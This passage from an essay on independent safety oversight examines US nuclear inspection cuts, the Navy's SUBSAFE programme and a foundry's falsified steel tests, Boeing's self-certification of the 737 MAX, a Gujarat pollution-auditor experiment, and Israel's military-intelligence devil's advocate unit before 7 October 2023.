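| Problem-solving, indicators and events | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) sets out two important changes that the commissioners made to King's proposals. They kept a separate team inspection of how well each company finds and fixes its own problems, which King had wanted to abolish, but with a smaller team and every three years instead of two. They also scheduled a new 175-hour engineering inspection every three years, rather than annually as King had proposed. That averages 58 hours a year, nearly 80% less than the 280 under the old programme.

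Supporters of the cuts point to the long improvement in safety and to how little some inspections find. Over ten years, inspectors looking at how companies handled problems recorded 972 findings. Only 12 were rated white, the second-lowest grade, and none of those 12 came from the special team inspections. Nuclear News' *Power & Operations* reports that 90 of the 95 operating reactors earned the NRC's top assessment for 2025. Resident inspectors will stay at every plant, and the NRC can restore inspection hours if performance declines.

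Those are good reasons to cut some inspections, but Davis-Besse also had top ratings while its reactor lid was corroding. *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) argued that the case for engineering inspections should not depend on how serious their findings are, because the inspections look for equipment that is getting close to failure. A minor finding may mean that inspectors caught a problem early. King's staff conceded that, with fewer large team inspections, "some latent issues may be missed".

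In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell approved most of the cuts but objected to King's suggestion that inspection hours had hardly changed since 2000. They had peaked near 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012. Crowell also recalled a lesson of Three Mile Island, that the NRC had become too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to existing ones. The commissioners' decision describes the agency's focus as shifting "from oversight to licensing".

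Critics outside the agency worry more about its independence. Former chair Allison Macfarlane told CNN that Japan's regulators had let the owner of the Fukushima plant inspect itself before the 2011 disaster (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency*). An NRC employee who spoke to Nilsen did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but said that inspectors had made significant findings that the plants had missed.

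NRC inspectors will now generally publish a finding only if the problem has had an actual effect, such as putting safety equipment out of action. Companies must still correct smaller faults, but fewer of them will appear in public reports. This is the change that most resembles the conditions at Davis-Besse. The NRC is also reducing the time that inspectors spend reviewing boric acid corrosion. Its regional office responsible for Davis-Besse refused to concur with the proposal. The same accident is unlikely to happen again, because companies now examine reactor lids much more closely, but a slow fault somewhere else could again produce only minor symptoms for years.

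Marzano said the cuts mean relying more on plant owners to find their own problems. He and Crowell said INPO complements the NRC, and Crowell warned against treating it as a replacement. INPO's reviewers may well catch some of what the NRC's inspectors no longer look for, but the public will be less likely to find out whether they did.

The NRC plans to assess the new programme by December 2028, less than three years after the vote, and then to review its agreement with INPO. The corrosion at Davis-Besse went unnoticed for at least four years. A similar fault that began under the new rules could still be undetected when the assessment is due, so good safety indicators then would be weak evidence that the cuts had done no harm.

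## Divided authority in US submarine safety

The Columbia investigators had the US Navy's submarines in mind when they urged NASA to separate its safety rulings from its projects. The Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, divides power over each vessel among three offices, any of which can hold up the vessel's certification. The programme began after the loss of USS Thresher in 1963, and in the next forty years the Navy lost no submarine certified under it. But for about thirty years a metallurgist at a supplier's foundry falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls, and none of the Navy's checks caught her.

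### The loss of the Thresher

Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows exactly what happened, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the water. Salt spray shorted electrical components, shutting down the reactor and leaving the submarine without propulsion. Blowing the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air should still have brought it up, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

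The shipyard had some warning. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last overhaul, workers tested only 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, because the tests were not allowed to delay the vessel. About 14% of those joints were substandard. If the rest were no better, the submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

### Keeping the water out

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later and deliberately kept its scope narrow. The programme aims only to keep seawater out of the submarine and to make sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, so a submarine can meet every SUBSAFE requirement and still catch fire. Engineers map every structure, system and component that matters to either aim, and strict rules apply to all work on these parts. Limiting the programme to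 a few dangers makes it easier for the Navy to refuse exceptions.

The Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", which means statements of fact about the work, based on observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. This includes weld records, pressure-test results and the signatures of the people who did the work. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, even if it was done well.

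This rule settles in advance who has the burden of proof. Before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly could not prove that the O-rings would fail in the cold, and the launch went ahead. Under SUBSAFE, an engineer who doubts a pipe joint can ask for the evidence that it is sound.

### One request, three offices

All three offices belong to Naval Sea Systems Command, which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships. The programme manager looks after cost and schedule and has to deliver a submarine that meets the rules. The technical authority is responsible for the rules. The safety and quality office checks that everyone has followed them.

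Suppose a shipyard finds that a seawater valve does not meet its specification, and a replacement will take four months to arrive. The programme manager, who would have to explain the delay, cannot waive the requirement and must ask the technical authority. The request goes to a warrant holder, an expert with formal authority from the Navy over that subject. The warrant holder assesses the risks, discusses them with the other two offices, and approves or refuses the departure from the specification. Approval may come with conditions, such as a depth limit or a repair at the next return to port.

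NASA (2002) found that the Navy accepts such departures on submarines already in service after careful analysis, but rarely accepts them on new ones, where the safety office must also agree. Shipyards can settle some smaller departures themselves, within written limits. The paperwork stays on file for the life of the submarine.

Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with representatives of the other two offices in the room. The official must address any dissent and confirm that both representatives agree. Either representative can stop the process until the problem is resolved. Unlike a formal dissent at NASA, a SUBSAFE objection can therefore prevent a decision.

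The separation was incomplete. In 2002 one admiral headed both the programme that bought new submarines and the directorate that contained the safety office. Running the programme also made him the official who certified those submarines. However, he could not relax the technical requirements on his own, because final authority over them lay outside his command.

The arrangement also needs enough experts to make those rulings. By 1998 the command was losing about 750 engineers a year. It had hired 1,000 by 2002, for a net gain of 300, but Sullivan told Congress he still worried about its ability to support and oversee submarine work.

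### Two kinds of audit

In a functional audit, the safety office examines an organisation's policies, procedures and some of its work in progress. It audits shipyards, contractors, the fleet and its own headquarters. A certification audit covers one submarine at the end of construction or of an overhaul lasting more than six months. The shipyard and the fleet audit the submarine after shorter overhauls.

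Certification auditors sample the records and the installed equipment, then trace a few critical components to find out who installed and inspected each part, whether those people were qualified, who witnessed the tests, where the metal came from and how tough its batch was. NASA did not routinely do this before shuttle launches. The safety office draws auditors from Navy laboratories, shipyards and field offices, so they know the work first-hand, like the reviewers INPO borrows from other utilities.

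Auditors write each fault on a card. The shipyard must resolve the most important faults to the Navy's satisfaction before the crew starts its "fast cruise", a rehearsal at the pier that precedes sea trials. Once a submarine is in service, its squadron audits the crew's maintenance. The crew must find the cause of each fault and report what they have done about it. The report is due within 15 days if the fault affects certification, or 60 days if it does not.

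The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026) found that the Navy had followed these rules on the three submarines it examined. In June 2023, squadron auditors rated the SUBSAFE programme aboard USS New Hampshire below standard and listed six deficiencies, all of which the crew dealt with on time. At headquarters, the programme office for attack submarines had closed 14 of 15 audit recommendations from 2024 and 2025, and the one still open concerned records the office had not kept properly. These auditors evidently find faults and pursue them. But the inspector general's team relied on interviews and paperwork, including only four maintenance packages, and reported no physical tests of its own.

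Every year, headquarters staff who work on submarines watch a film about the Thresher. They listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. The training also covers Challenger. Nobody seems to have measured what the training achieves, but it is plainly aimed at people who have never seen a submarine sink and might stop believing that one could. Many of the designers and senior managers also go to sea on the trials, so their lives depend on the work.

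### The record since 1963

Between 1915 and 1963, by Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy does not count Scorpion against SUBSAFE because it had not certified the submarine, and because evidence that Sullivan did not describe suggests the programme would not have prevented the loss. Leaving Scorpion out is fair when judging how safe certified submarines are. But the Navy was still operating an uncertified submarine five years after the Thresher sank, so the programme was not yet protecting the whole fleet.

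Submarines clearly became safer, even counting the loss of Scorpion. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those forty years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1 in 40,000.

It is much harder to say how much of that was due to SUBSAFE. The earlier period includes two world wars and far cruder vessels, and the 16 losses cover every kind of accident, while SUBSAFE deals only with flooding and recovery from it. If, for example, three of the 16 were the kind SUBSAFE addresses, the Navy could have expected 2.5 more over the next forty years at the same rate, with about an 8% chance of none even if it had changed nothing.

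The loss record also did not reflect a serious decline. In 1984, when no certified submarine had been lost in two decades, the Navy ordered a thorough review of the programme. Audits found discrepancies, and SUBSAFE components had a number of breakdowns. The Challenger disaster added urgency to the work of a group of senior specialists, who concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals. Auditors found this normalisation of deviance before it caused the loss of a submarine.

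Shipyard audits began in 1963, but the Navy made the safety and quality office an independent organisation only in September 1985, in the middle of this trouble. The present three-way split therefore can't explain the first 22 years of the record.

### What NASA learned from the Navy

NASA and the Navy began comparing their safety practices in August 2002. NASA's interim report is dated 20 December, six weeks before Columbia broke up. It noted that NASA's programme managers had full authority over their own technical requirements, and that programmes had historically waived many they could not meet. NASA's safety staff advised projects, worked on them and checked them, roles that sometimes conflicted. The team suggested that NASA consider a separately funded office to verify compliance. It thought a central technical authority like the Navy's might not be practical, but the Columbia board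 recommended an independent one the following year.

During the week Columbia launched, 40 Navy personnel attended briefings on shuttle safety at Kennedy Space Center. In May 2003, 45 senior NASA managers attended a seminar on the Challenger launch decision at the Washington Navy Yard. The Navy had been using the Challenger accident in its training, but NASA had not yet built a formal course around it.

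NASA's admiring account should be discounted somewhat, because the Navy's safety office co-led the exchange and the Navy reviewed the text. The Navy also had a stable and well-understood technology, an advantage that Leveson and colleagues identified in the classic high-reliability organisations. Each class of submarine builds on the specifications of earlier ones, so the Navy can tell contractors both what to achieve and how to do it. An organisation working with newer technology may not know enough to give such detailed instructions.

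### Falsified tests at a steel foundry

The Navy requires the steel castings in submarine hulls to be strong and tough enough to withstand events such as a collision. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist who became head of the laboratory at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, changed failing test results into passing ones from 1985 to 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that she did this for over 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry produced for the Navy, and that 30 submarines were affected.

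Thomas told investigators that she might have done it because the Navy wanted the steel tested at −100°F (−73°C), which she considered "a stupid requirement", according to HeraldNet's *Feds*. The judge called it a crime of "pride and ego". She was in effect granting her own exceptions, which only the Navy's technical authority may do, and because she never requested one, nobody else knew there was anything to review.

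The Justice Department's accounts do not specify what outside auditors checked at the foundry, or whether these castings came under SUBSAFE, although its boundary includes the pressure hull. The Navy's audits of suppliers and submarines suggest why nobody noticed the fraud. In 2002, its supplier audits focused on whether a company controlled its processes properly. Certification auditors traced critical parts back to the toughness data for their batch, but Thomas had falsified toughness data, so an auditor would have found a complete record from a qualified person, with a passing result. Shipyards also checked incoming material, but the one NASA visited used non-destructive methods, and measuring toughness generally requires breaking a sample.

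This was a common-cause failure. The foundry, the shipbuilders and the Navy could all check the paperwork, but their checks all relied on one person's honesty, so having more auditors read the same test cards would not have helped.

The fraud came to light in May 2017, when a metallurgist training to replace Thomas noticed suspicious results. Someone had altered the test cards. The successor had the expertise to recognise the problem, had access to the original cards and had not helped write them. The foundry's owner, Bradken, told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested they were not due to fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020) records the company's admission that this hindered the Navy's efforts to address the risk.

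Thomas received a 30-month prison sentence in February 2022. By then the Navy had spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts and the danger to its submarines. TWZ's *Metallurgist Admits To Falsifying Navy Submarine Steel Strength Test Results* reports that the court had heard no evidence that any hull had failed. The Navy still has to monitor some of the castings, however.

The company selling the steel also owned the laboratory that vouched for it. Researchers have tried to remove similar conflicts of interest in experiments on auditors' incentives. Independent retesting would have been a cheap defence. If the bad batches were spread evenly over the years, retesting one randomly chosen batch a year would have had about a 97% chance of exposing the fraud within five years.

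## Who picks and pays the checker, at Boeing and in Gujarat

American aviation law deliberately allows an arrangement similar to the one at the Tacoma foundry. Boeing's own employees do much of the safety checking of new Boeing aircraft on behalf of the regulator, the FAA. They did so for the 737 MAX, and after the FAA approved it, two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. We can't tell from the crashes how much the checkers' dependence on Boeing mattered. Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors filed far fewer false reports after researchers changed who chose and paid them.

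### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

An airliner cannot enter service in the United States until the FAA has certified that its design meets the safety rules. The agency has too few engineers to check every part of a design, so for more than fifty years it has used its legal power to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes an older system in which the FAA appointed each delegate individually. Many delegates worked for the manufacturer, but an FAA contact oversaw each one's work. In 2005 the FAA created a system that let companies run their own units of delegates. Boeing received this authority in 2009 and then appointed the delegates itself, with little FAA involvement. The unit had about 1,500 members when investigators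 examined it after the crashes. The FAA office overseeing them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior.

Boeing paid its engineers under both systems, but who chose them and whom they talked to changed. The FAA wanted its experts to spend less time answering delegates' questions, and Boeing's managers and advisers became a buffer between the experts and the delegates. Delegates could contact the agency directly only about narrow technical points. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that delegates under the older system knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

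The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and handle anything new or safety-critical itself. In 2013, it had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### Where the warnings about MCAS stopped

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. But the MAX's larger engines made it handle differently close to a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor near the nose indicated that the aircraft was pitched too high against the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

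In November 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing considered about four seconds typical. Several delegates later knew about the test, but none told the FAA, because no rule required it.

In June 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. A delegate approved the plan. The committee's report acknowledges that the description was technically accurate, and that Boeing did tell the FAA about MCAS and sometimes called it new. Boeing's lawyers said the meeting had only decided to keep the name MCAS. But the employees had written that they chose the wording to avoid extra scrutiny and training.

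In December 2015 a delegate asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. It could, because the MAX had two of these sensors but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had built a safer version for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let a pilot override it by pulling back on the stick.

On 30 March 2016 the MAX's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

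That June a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. The delegate who had asked about the sensor recommended a closer look. Another Boeing employee asked what would happen if the sensor failed, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. At a meeting on 22 June, Boeing found "no real requirement violation", agreed a minor adjustment, and decided that a faulty sensor was no reason to redesign the system. Boeing later said its experts and pilots had expected crews to cope with familiar techniques, although the 2012 simulator test was a reason to doubt that.

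On both fatal flights, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The delegate had noticed this problem and raised it, but Boeing settled the matter internally and nobody told the FAA.

The FAA might have missed the danger anyway. Its own test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected tests they took part in, but they did not tell the FAA offices responsible for training and for overseeing Boeing. Boeing had not updated the certification plans that should have informed those offices. The FAA had also kept the authority to approve two safety analyses covering MCAS, then delegated both approvals to Boeing in the final months. In January 2017, the FAA rejected one analysis because it needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing.

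An international team that reviewed the certification with the benefit of hindsight thought the FAA would probably have found the danger if its engineers had fully understood MCAS. After the first crash, the FAA's draft review found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no breach of the rules, so even a stricter compliance check might have passed the aircraft.

### Pressure on the delegates

The committee's report says the delegates didn't tell the FAA about MCAS partly because of a narrow view of what the rules required. There is little sign that fear kept them silent, and the delegate who asked about the sensor was evidently willing to raise awkward questions inside Boeing.

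But delegates did report pressure when Boeing surveyed them in November 2016. Of the more than 520 who replied, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But 39% of 520 is about 200 people, which would be about 14% of the unit if it already had 1,500 members, even if nobody else had felt pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report pressure, which does not mean they felt safe doing so. Without a similar survey from before 2009, no one can tell whether the company-run unit made the pressure worse.

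The regulator's staff felt pressure too. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA's certification service said outside pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff answered the survey. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) includes a more reassuring account from FAA officials, who said a 2023 survey showed that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution, though the response rate was still only 37%.

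The committee's Democratic staff, who wanted tighter regulation, wrote its report. But its main finding, that the FAA delegated too much and did not understand MCAS well enough, matches the international team's.

In 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture and its delegation unit. The panel included people from NASA, the FAA, labour unions, airlines and other manufacturers. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in February 2024, drew on more than 250 interviews. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the unit's management, which left fewer opportunities to interfere with delegates or retaliate against them, but that managers could still punish a delegate through salary or furlough rankings. Some delegates doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them. The FAA accepted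 all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

Boeing has since regained another delegated power, the right to issue the airworthiness certificate that each newly built aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA had taken over this job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA gave the work back to Boeing entirely because the two had been reaching similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, Associated Press). The agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

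Those similar findings are a good sign about Boeing's final inspections, but they are much weaker evidence about design work, where a delegate may have a doubt that no inspection of a finished aircraft would reveal.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Too much else was going on at Boeing to isolate the effect of the checkers' dependence on the company. Boeing was competing hard with Airbus, the FAA was short of experienced staff, and the FAA's offices did not share what they knew. To find out whether checkers report differently when the company they check picks and pays them, researchers need to vary those arrangements while keeping other things the same. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did that, working with Gujarat's environmental regulator, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

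Since 1996 Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire a certified private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution in the plant's air and water, and reports to the regulator. The rules include some sensible safeguards. For example, a firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for false reporting. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and could shop around. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

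The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
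3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some plants under the old system. There, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. Under the new system, this share was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%.

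The same auditing firms in Gujarat reported more truthfully when the rewards changed, so the new system did not simply bring in more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm with itself. The firms' bias was therefore not fixed, although some psychologists have argued that auditors closely involved with their clients cannot be impartial, however hard they try.

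Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was modest but concentrated among the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

### Why the four parts work together

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat visits and accuracy bonuses as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some evidence that the bonuses brought a further improvement in the second year, but that evidence did not come from random variation.

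A simple calculation shows why the parts might depend on one another. Suppose an honest failing report would cost an auditor future business worth *F*. A false pass would cost *D* if someone exposed it, and the chance of exposure is *p*. A false pass then pays whenever

*F* > *p* × *D*

Under the old system, *F* was substantial because a strict auditor could easily lose clients, and *p* was close to zero because the regulator gave reports only a cursory review. Random assignment and central payment removed most of *F*, and the repeat visits raised *p*. If the colleges selected visits independently, there was about a 90% chance that they would recheck at least one of ten visits on which an auditor had falsified readings. Higher fees raised *D* because an auditor had more to lose by being excluded.

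Changing only one part of the audit system might have achieved little. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with some rechecking. A higher fee without rechecking would give a dishonest auditor more money for the same false report.

Boeing's delegates face a similar calculation. *F* includes their pay and their place in the furlough rankings. *p* was low when 24 FAA engineers oversaw 1,500 delegates. *D* was uncertain, because the FAA seldom removes a delegate and once took more than three years to do it. The comparison is loose, since the delegates who knew about MCAS may have kept quiet without weighing these factors. But it suggests the panel was right to worry about salaries even after Boeing reorganised the unit.

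The Gujarat result may not fully apply to other kinds of audit. A pollution reading has a correct value that a second engineer can measure, whereas the Boeing meeting in June 2016 had to judge how frightened pilots would behave. Random assignment also sacrificed almost no expertise in Gujarat, because auditors needed to know little about a particular plant. It would sacrifice much more in certifying an airliner, which requires detailed knowledge of the aircraft.

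### Keeping the insiders' knowledge

That loss is the best argument for delegation. Aviation regulators around the world use manufacturers' employees because those employees know the product, and have relied on them more as aircraft have become more complicated. The MAX partly supports the argument. A Boeing engineer asked about the single sensor, while some of the FAA engineers overseeing the company were new and had little certification experience. NASA's engineers had a similar problem with Boeing's Starliner.

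Defenders of delegation can also point to the safety record. US airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018. But most of the airliners flying then were types the FAA had certified before Boeing began running its own unit, so the record is only weak evidence for the newer system.

The FAA can keep using Boeing's experts without letting Boeing control everything about their role. Under the agency's older system, Boeing engineers did the checking, but the FAA appointed them and spoke to them directly. The 2020 law that created the expert panel partly restored this by requiring the FAA to approve new members of the unit and barring companies from stopping them contacting the agency. Neither change protects a delegate's salary. The FAA could go further by setting delegates' pay and collecting the money from Boeing, as Gujarat's central fund might have done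 with plants. Even then, engineers who hoped for promotion at Boeing would still have a reason to please the company.

Nuclear utilities get round this by borrowing reviewers from one another. That would be difficult for Boeing, because most of the outside experts on large airliners work for Airbus. AI companies have the same difficulty when they look for outside evaluators who understand their models.

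Rechecking a sample of the insiders' work takes fewer outside experts than redoing all of it, but it has to happen early enough. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing its engineers warned that audits months or years after a delegate's decision were unlikely to catch an unsafe design. For design work, the FAA could pick some of a manufacturer's tests at random and repeat them with its own pilots before certification. Repeating the 2012 simulator test with several FAA pilots might have revealed how long some of them took to react to MCAS.

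In 2025 and 2026, the FAA and Boeing inspected finished aircraft in alternate weeks. This was a weaker check than Gujarat's repeat visits, because Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing results and the two sides generally examined different aircraft. If the FAA instead made unannounced inspections of one in five aircraft that Boeing had just passed, it could compare two verdicts on the same aircraft. It would also do fewer than half as many inspections as it did under the alternating schedule.

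## Devil's advocates in Israeli military intelligence

A small unit in Israeli military intelligence exists to raise doubts, and it can send its objections directly to generals and ministers. In September 2023 its head argued that Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation, but the army kept to its view that Hamas wanted calm. On 7 October Hamas led an attack on Israel in which the attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

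### The surprise of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, had excellent information about Egypt's plans. Bar-Joseph writes in *Between Two Failures*, a Hebrew comparison of 1973 and 2023, that Aman even had the minutes of the 1972 meeting at which President Anwar Sadat ordered preparations for war. But Aman's leaders still believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis came to call this belief "the conception".

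In April 1973 very good sources warned that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Egypt had planned to, but waited because Syria was not ready. When no attack came, Aman's analysts took it as further proof that they were right, much as shuttle managers took each safe landing as proof that scorched seals were acceptable.

A government inquiry, the Agranat Commission, found that only Aman's research division had written the national assessment before the 1973 war. Israel therefore had other intelligence bodies write their own assessments. Superiors had ignored a lieutenant who predicted the war, so Aman also told any analyst who disagreed with the official view to circulate a "different opinion" memo. Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas* recounts that Aman set up a department in 1974 to contradict its own assessments. The department's nickname, *ipcha mistabra*, is Aramaic for "the opposite turned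 out to be true".

### Direct access, few staff

Kuperwasser described the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), soon after finishing five years as head of the research division, whose papers the unit criticised. Its staff were experienced officers with a reputation for unconventional thinking, and the analysts respected them. They also wrote counter-assessments and examined how things might suddenly get much worse, even when nobody in the defence establishment expected it. Their memos went directly to the head of Aman and to all the major decision-makers, so the research division could not block them. Traditionally, a colonel ran the unit and answered to the head of Aman.

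INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024) reviews a history of the devil's advocate unit, whose writers had access to internal documents. They found that the unit was most effective when the head of Aman trusted its chief, and that constant criticism strained its relations with the analysts. An earlier head of Aman, Tamir Hayman, had turned it into a civilian body. By the time of the attack, it consisted of one civilian employee and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024), a study for an American defence research institute.

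The unit's job also put it at a disadvantage, because a unit that must argue against the research division will usually be wrong if the division is usually right. One of its heads said in 2008 that its contrary assessments had seldom proved correct. An exception came in 2000, when the unit predicted that Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon would bring quiet to the northern border, while the official assessment was that it would lead to disaster.

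### Warnings in September 2023

The main evidence of what the unit did before the attack is a letter its head wrote on 3 December 2023. Israel's Channel 12 obtained the letter, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports its contents. According to the letter, he circulated papers containing his warning on 21 and 26 September. He repeated the warning in a speech at Aman's annual strategic assessment on the 26th, and the next day at a weekly debate before the head of Aman.

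He argued that Hamas would soon act because the region was changing to its disadvantage. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, showed signs of recovery. He wrote that both papers went to "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon", though that doesn't establish that any of them read the papers.

Kuperwasser wrote a Hebrew essay on the failure, *The Perfect Storm*, at least a year after the Channel 12 report. In it he says it is not known whether the unit ever published a view of Hamas's intentions that differed from the research division's. The letter is also self-serving, written after the disaster by someone whose job had been to prevent it. But it gives dates and describes a debate in front of the head of Aman, who could easily have contradicted it, so the officer probably did challenge the assessment.

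It is less clear that he foresaw anything like 7 October. A "confrontation" could mean something much smaller than an invasion. In Hanauer and Connell's translation, the headline of Channel 12's story describes him as imagining "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". He seems to have been right about Hamas's intentions but wrong about the scale of the attack. A commander who fully believed him might have sent more troops to the border, though perhaps not enough to stop thousands of attackers.

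Kuperwasser reports that two weeks before the attack, Yaron Finkelman, who commanded Israel's southern forces, asked Aman to re-examine its view of Hamas. Aman gave the task to the head of the research division's Palestinian desk, who saw no reason to change the assessment. Hanauer and Connell, writing earlier, knew of no senior request for an alternative analysis before the morning of the attack. If Kuperwasser is right, Aman gave the review to the people whose assessment Finkelman doubted, even though it had a unit designed for such reviews.

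### Why nobody changed course

The army released some of the findings of its own inquiry in February 2025. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that the army had misunderstood Hamas for decades. Bar-Joseph quotes a summary the army gave to journalists, according to which Aman judged that Hamas could be restrained and was not preparing for a wide war. Aman also assumed that if it was wrong, its surveillance would reveal an attack in time. It had made the same assumption in 1973, when it relied on listening devices planted in Egypt. Trust in surveillance as a backup may have led to the overcompensation Scott Sagan described.

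Aman also had much more specific evidence than the unit's head reportedly used. In 2018 and again in 2022, it had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass assault, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall", and had dismissed it as aspirational. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, compared the plan with Hamas's training exercises. She warned senior intelligence officers that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". One replied that the scenario was "completely imaginary".

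The sergeant believed her warning, but that was not enough to get it acted on, and she sent it to only a few people. Kuperwasser thinks a "different opinion" memo would have reached senior commanders and obliged them to respond, but nobody wrote one before the attack. Analysts rarely used the procedure even in 2007, when he suggested that official assessments might already incorporate their views. The head of the devil's advocate unit could reach everyone but reportedly argued mainly from regional politics. Combining his argument and access with the sergeant's evidence from the training grounds would have made a much stronger case.

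Having several intelligence bodies did not help either. Kuperwasser counts at least five with some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza. They used similar information and methods, and all of them failed, which makes this another common-cause failure.

During the night of 6 October the army saw several warning signs, including Hamas members switching on Israeli SIM cards. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that other signs were reassuring and senior officers had only partial information. Amit Saar, then head of the research division, later said he could not have changed the conception of Hamas in one night.

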